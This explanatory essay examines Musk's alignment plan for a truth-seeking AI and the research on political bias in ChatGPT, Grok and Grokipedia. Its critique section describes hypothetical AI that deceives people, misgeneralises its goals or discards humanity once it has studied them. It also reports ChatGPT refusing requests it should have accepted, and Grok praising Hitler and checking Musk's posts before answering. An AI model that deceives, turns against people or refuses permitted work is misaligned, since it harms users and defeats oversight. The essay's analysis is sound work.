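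Musk's comparison of ChatGPT to HAL assumes that an AI's caution about climate or race would lead it to deceive people about its own plans. A film is not evidence that this happens, and MASK does not test it. According to AI Lab Watch, the benchmark "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI that causes a disaster by pursuing aims its makers never intended.

### Would a curious AI spare humanity?

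Musk told Carlson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. He compared people with chimpanzees, which humans could wipe out but choose not to (UnHerd, 2023). At the xAI launch, he said that Mars, which he loves, is much less interesting than an Earth with humans on it.

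The most thorough reply is Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander. He pointed out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also decide that simulated people took fewer resources to study than real ones. Once it had finished studying people, it would have no reason to keep them around.

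Alexander also doubted that anyone could build such an AI on purpose. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals could produce that behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour later. An AI that wanted complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system might explore diligently for years and then prefer an empty solar system, which is easier to know completely. He thought an AI that follows orders would be safer to build, since its owner could at least tell it to stop.

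Seeking the truth also differs from telling it. A psychologist may mislead volunteers about the purpose of an experiment to learn the truth about them. An AI could likewise be very curious and still deceive people, so Musk's remedy does not fix the fault he found in ChatGPT.

Musk's best defence is that the alternatives have problems too. He called his plan "the best thing I can come up with" and said that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. Alexander sympathised, and said it felt "creepy" to build in the values of one group. But building a truth-seeking AI involves similar decisions, because someone has to choose which answers to reward as true. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler made this point about Grok in Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. He said language models are "not tied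 to any absolute truth" and that their makers can get whatever viewpoint they want from them.

Musk had one more argument against programming morality, which he called the Waluigi problem after the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's games. He said an AI that learns exactly what good behaviour is also learns its opposite, and could flip to it. Alexander saw little evidence of this, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to oppose Nazism and it had not started praising Hitler. He added that if the problem were real, a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer boring moon rocks to people. Musk's answer at the launch was that physics has no opposite, so an AI that sticks to reality cannot flip. But an AI could still lose its wish to discover the laws of physics and come to want the opposite, even if the laws themselves may have no opposite.

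## Was ChatGPT politically slanted, and has Grok been less so?

Musk was right that ChatGPT leaned left in early 2023. Several researchers gave it political questionnaires that winter and spring and got similar results, and OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. ChatGPT still leans left in most tests, usually mildly. Grok also leaned left at first. xAI has since moved it to the right, though not reliably to the centre.

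### The first questionnaires

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, analysed ChatGPT's politics on 6 December 2022, six days after its release, and again on Christmas Eve. By then he thought OpenAI was correcting a lean, and he praised the chatbot for "striving for neutrality", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is politically left-wing*. He changed his mind after a bigger round of tests in January. Rozado (2023) gave ChatGPT 15 questionnaires, and its answers leaned left on 14 of them. Musk had therefore made his first complaints before there was much evidence for them.

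Hartmann and colleagues tested ChatGPT that January on the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that scores people from −10 to 10 on economics and on social freedom. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a critique of such tests, reports that ChatGPT scored about −7 on economics (well to the left) and about −5 on social freedom (fairly libertarian).

In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) tried to measure ChatGPT's slant without relying on a questionnaire's definition of the political centre. They had ChatGPT answer political questions as itself and then as a supporter of one side or the other. Because its answers vary by chance, they asked each question 100 times. ChatGPT's own answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat in the United States, a supporter of Lula in Brazil and a Labour voter in Britain. The weakness of this design is that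 ChatGPT also supplied the partisans' answers, so if it caricatured Republicans, it would have looked further from real Republicans than it was.

The main objection to the questionnaires is that they forced ChatGPT to choose. Hartmann's team allowed it to answer only on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and Rozado also made it pick from a list. Few people use a chatbot that way, and one that would set out both sides of the abortion debate in conversation can't do so when it has to pick a single answer. The researchers also did little checking. Hartmann's team repeated their original prompt only once. Still, 14 of the 15 results leaned the same way, which is hard to attribute to chance or to one badly written questionnaire.

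OpenAI responded in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* on 16 February 2023, the day before Musk called for TruthGPT. It called many of the concerns about bias "valid" and admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have accepted, but denied that any bias was intentional. In its guidelines, it told the people rating answers not to favour any political group, and it called the biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features".

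That denial is plausible, because a model can pick up a slant without anyone intending it. According to the University of East Anglia, Motoki's team suggested two possible sources: biases in the training text that the developers had failed to remove, and an algorithm that amplified them. Musk's phrase "training AI to be woke" suggests that OpenAI slanted the model deliberately, which none of these studies could show.

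### How far ChatGPT leans now

OpenAI later built its own test. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that run from heated liberal to heated conservative. One of the immigration prompts complains of "racist border militarization", and another asks why the military isn't stopping an invasion. GPT-5 then grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

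- dismissing the user's political views
- amplifying the user's political anger
- giving political opinions as its own
- covering only one side
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. The worst of those, o3, had scored 0.138. Unjustified refusals, which Alex Epstein complained about in 2022, had become rare. OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

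The 0.01% figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles politically slanted questions because, as OpenAI acknowledges, few people ask them. The scores also count bias in either direction, so they cannot show a lean to the left. One hint of asymmetry is that heated liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than heated conservative ones did.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested something closer to Epstein's complaint. It gave six models 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as requests for persuasive essays on each side of an issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped both sides equally well. GPT-5 did so 89% of the time, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two Claude models, which scored between 94% and 97%. Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

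OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own model grade itself, GPT-5 in OpenAI's test and Claude in Anthropic's. Anthropic did publish its prompts, and when it had GPT-5 regrade a sample, GPT-5 agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time. Anthropic's test also scored two competitors slightly above Claude. But Anthropic ran Claude with standing instructions to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 without them, which may have lowered GPT-5's score. Gemini also ran without them, though, and came first.

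In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) measured which positions models take when pressed to choose. They put eight models through 20 role-plays on subjects such as unions and surveillance cameras. Over four stages, each model had to weigh conflicting loyalties, name what it would not give up and finally justify what it had sacrificed. Three AI judges scored the replies on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative, for a total between −100 (right) and 100 (left).

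Seven of the eight models leaned left by a statistically significant margin. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, slightly right of centre, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Khetan and Khetan also give Grok's score as −22.7 in their text and −17.8 in a table of traits, without reconciling the three numbers. They tested the −7.8 average for significance.

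| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | Lean in Khetan and Khetan's test (positive is left) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 28.4 |
| xAI | 96% | −7.8 |
| Anthropic | 94% and 95% | 24.8 |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29.1 |
| Meta | 66% | 38.6 |

The two tests used different versions of most of these models, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, Google's model came first for even-handedness and leaned left about as much as OpenAI's, which is possible because a chatbot can help both sides equally and still favour one when it has to choose.

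Khetan and Khetan's judges also scored a deliberately balanced reply at 15.5, which suggests that the centre of the scale is above zero. Relative to that score, OpenAI's model was about 14 points to the left and Grok about 23 to the right. The scoring also counts moral certainty as a conservative trait and nuanced pragmatism as a liberal one, so a blunt chatbot scores further to the right whatever its opinions. By the paper's weights, those two traits account for about 30% of the gap between GPT and Grok in the trait table, but Grok would still have come out on the right without them.

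For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues showed 7,434 Americans AI replies to questions adapted from Reddit posts on 20 divisive issues. Participants gave their own position on each issue and rated a reply without knowing which model had written it. Replies from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side. Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' own tests as proprietary and opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic because it released its data and grading instructions.

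The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write replies with a short paragraph for each side. On average, approval of these replies differed by less than five percentage points between the two sides, and people liked them almost as much as replies that agreed with their own views. A simple instruction can therefore remove most of ChatGPT's default lean, at least on questions of values. The study left out purely factual disputes, where pleasing both sides could mean getting the facts wrong.

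Other evidence points to a mild lean that depends on the task. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts with typical Republican or Democratic views on subjects such as guns and abortion, then asked eight questions on other topics. The replies to an account with no stated views were closest in wording to those for a Democratic one, though eight questions is a very small test. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 24,717 writing prompts each, in Swedish, on issues in Sweden's 2026 election. ChatGPT produced neutral or ambivalent text more often than the other models.

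### Grok's move to the right

Grok became available to paying users of X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023. It soon gave progressive answers about climate change, social justice and transgender people. When Rozado gave it the Political Compass test, it scored slightly further left than ChatGPT. Musk said xAI would take "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

Scientific American reported that in February 2025 Musk was still complaining that "woke" ideas were hard to remove even from Grok, because the internet was full of them. That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens his case against OpenAI. If xAI could build a left-leaning chatbot while trying not to, ChatGPT's left lean is poor evidence that OpenAI intended it. Some of Grok's lean may also have come from OpenAI's models, which xAI used in training Grok.

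By May 2025 Grok's answers on climate had changed. When the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked Grok 3 whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet, it cited the findings of US government scientists and then set them against the arguments of people who play down the risk. ChatGPT and Gemini answered yes to the same question. Urgency is partly a matter of judgement, and many scientists would accept one of Grok's later answers, that the planet will endure while people and vulnerable species suffer. Théo Alves Da Costa, who runs the French nonprofit Data for Good, offered better evidence. He said Grok made misleading claims about the climate, including claims of conspiracy, roughly 10% of the time, and that no other major model did this.

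After a user complained in June that the chatbot was too progressive, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". In July xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, telling it to be "politically incorrect". Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and attacking people with Jewish surnames. xAI removed the instruction, then restored it on 15 July.

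This result is awkward for Musk, who had called political correctness the deadly danger. But one line in a system prompt does not prove that every attempt to make a chatbot less cautious will end this way.

The New York Times later analysed thousands of Grok's answers and found that xAI's updates had made them more conservative on many issues, sometimes shortly after Musk objected to an answer. Grok had once said it could not tell without more data whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but after the July update it blamed the left. Users also caught Grok 4 searching for Musk's posts before it answered political questions, which is not truth-seeking in any useful sense. xAI had to instruct it to rely on "independent analysis".

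### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Researchers can compare its large collection of articles with those by human editors on the same subjects.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie compared 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. They used Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral to rate each article on a scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. The four models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

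Grokipedia's articles were more positive about politicians from economically right-wing parties and more negative about those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia's articles favoured politicians from socially liberal parties, so Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some basis. Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy, which could have tilted the result. But when they removed the definition and repeated part of the test, 86% of the ratings did not change. They did not check the ratings against human readers' judgments.

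*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a program to estimate from each sentence whether its writer supports conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia says that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The program rated Grokipedia's biography as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans and 53% of 590 Democrats. The Democrats' average score was nearly the same on both sites.

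Koch and Posztos compared the biographies with politicians' voting records in Congress and found that the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seemed. The effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians moved to the left. This pattern differs from the favouritism towards Republicans that appears at first sight. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money got no detectable extra help.

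Grok may simply write about each politician in the voice of that person's supporters. Koch and Posztos did not test whether other language models do the same, and their program cannot distinguish taking a politician's side from describing that politician's views. Still, both studies found that Grokipedia's treatment of politicians depends more on their ideology than Wikipedia's does, which is a poor result for an encyclopedia sold as less biased.

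### Why studies of Grok disagree

Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), which gave 11 questionnaires to 24 chatbots, placed Grok with the left-leaning majority. Khetan and Khetan put Grok on the right two years later, and Anthropic found Grok about as even-handed as any model. Much of the disagreement comes from testing different versions. xAI has replaced the model repeatedly and rewritten its instructions in between, sometimes twice in a month, so a score from 2024 is weak evidence about Grok in 2026.

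The tests also measured different things, so their results are compatible. Anthropic's researchers checked whether Grok would argue either side on request, and it almost never refused. In Khetan and Khetan's role-plays, Grok had to pick a side, and it opposed both a carbon tax and a $25 minimum wage.

Averages also hide differences between issues. Stray and colleagues found that Grok's answers pleased liberals more on some issues and conservatives more on others. In the Swedish study, Grok 4.3 differed most from the other models on subjects such as migration, crime and gender. The centre-left Social Democrats were still the closest party to Grok overall, as they were to all six models, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American politicians,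 judges and voters, and found that the same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one subject and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

Musk can therefore fairly claim that Grok has been less left-leaning than ChatGPT in recent tests. But he had promised neutrality, and most people would not call Grok neutral just because its strong opinions in both directions average out to near zero.

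### What happens when people hear that a chatbot is biased

A chatbot's political slant does not necessarily change its users' opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues also had voters discuss policy with chatbots, and found no detectable effect on their opinions unless the researchers had told the chatbot to argue for a side. But accusations of bias can change how people respond to a chatbot, even when what it says is true.

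In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) cite Musk as one of the prominent people who call AI "woke". They tested whether perceived bias makes ChatGPT less persuasive, using 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works as its supporters hope or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed their belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful.

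Beforehand, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that chatbots have biases in no particular direction and that companies try to correct them. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The last group read the same warning along with details of Altman's possible political ties, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

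Without a warning, ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The reduction was 0.93 points after the plain partisan warning, making ChatGPT 23% less persuasive, and 0.86 points after the warning with the photograph, making it 28% less persuasive. The share of people who abandoned their belief altogether was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the photograph version.

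The people who saw that warning wrote more than the others and argued harder. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but the effect of the warnings did not differ significantly between the two parties.
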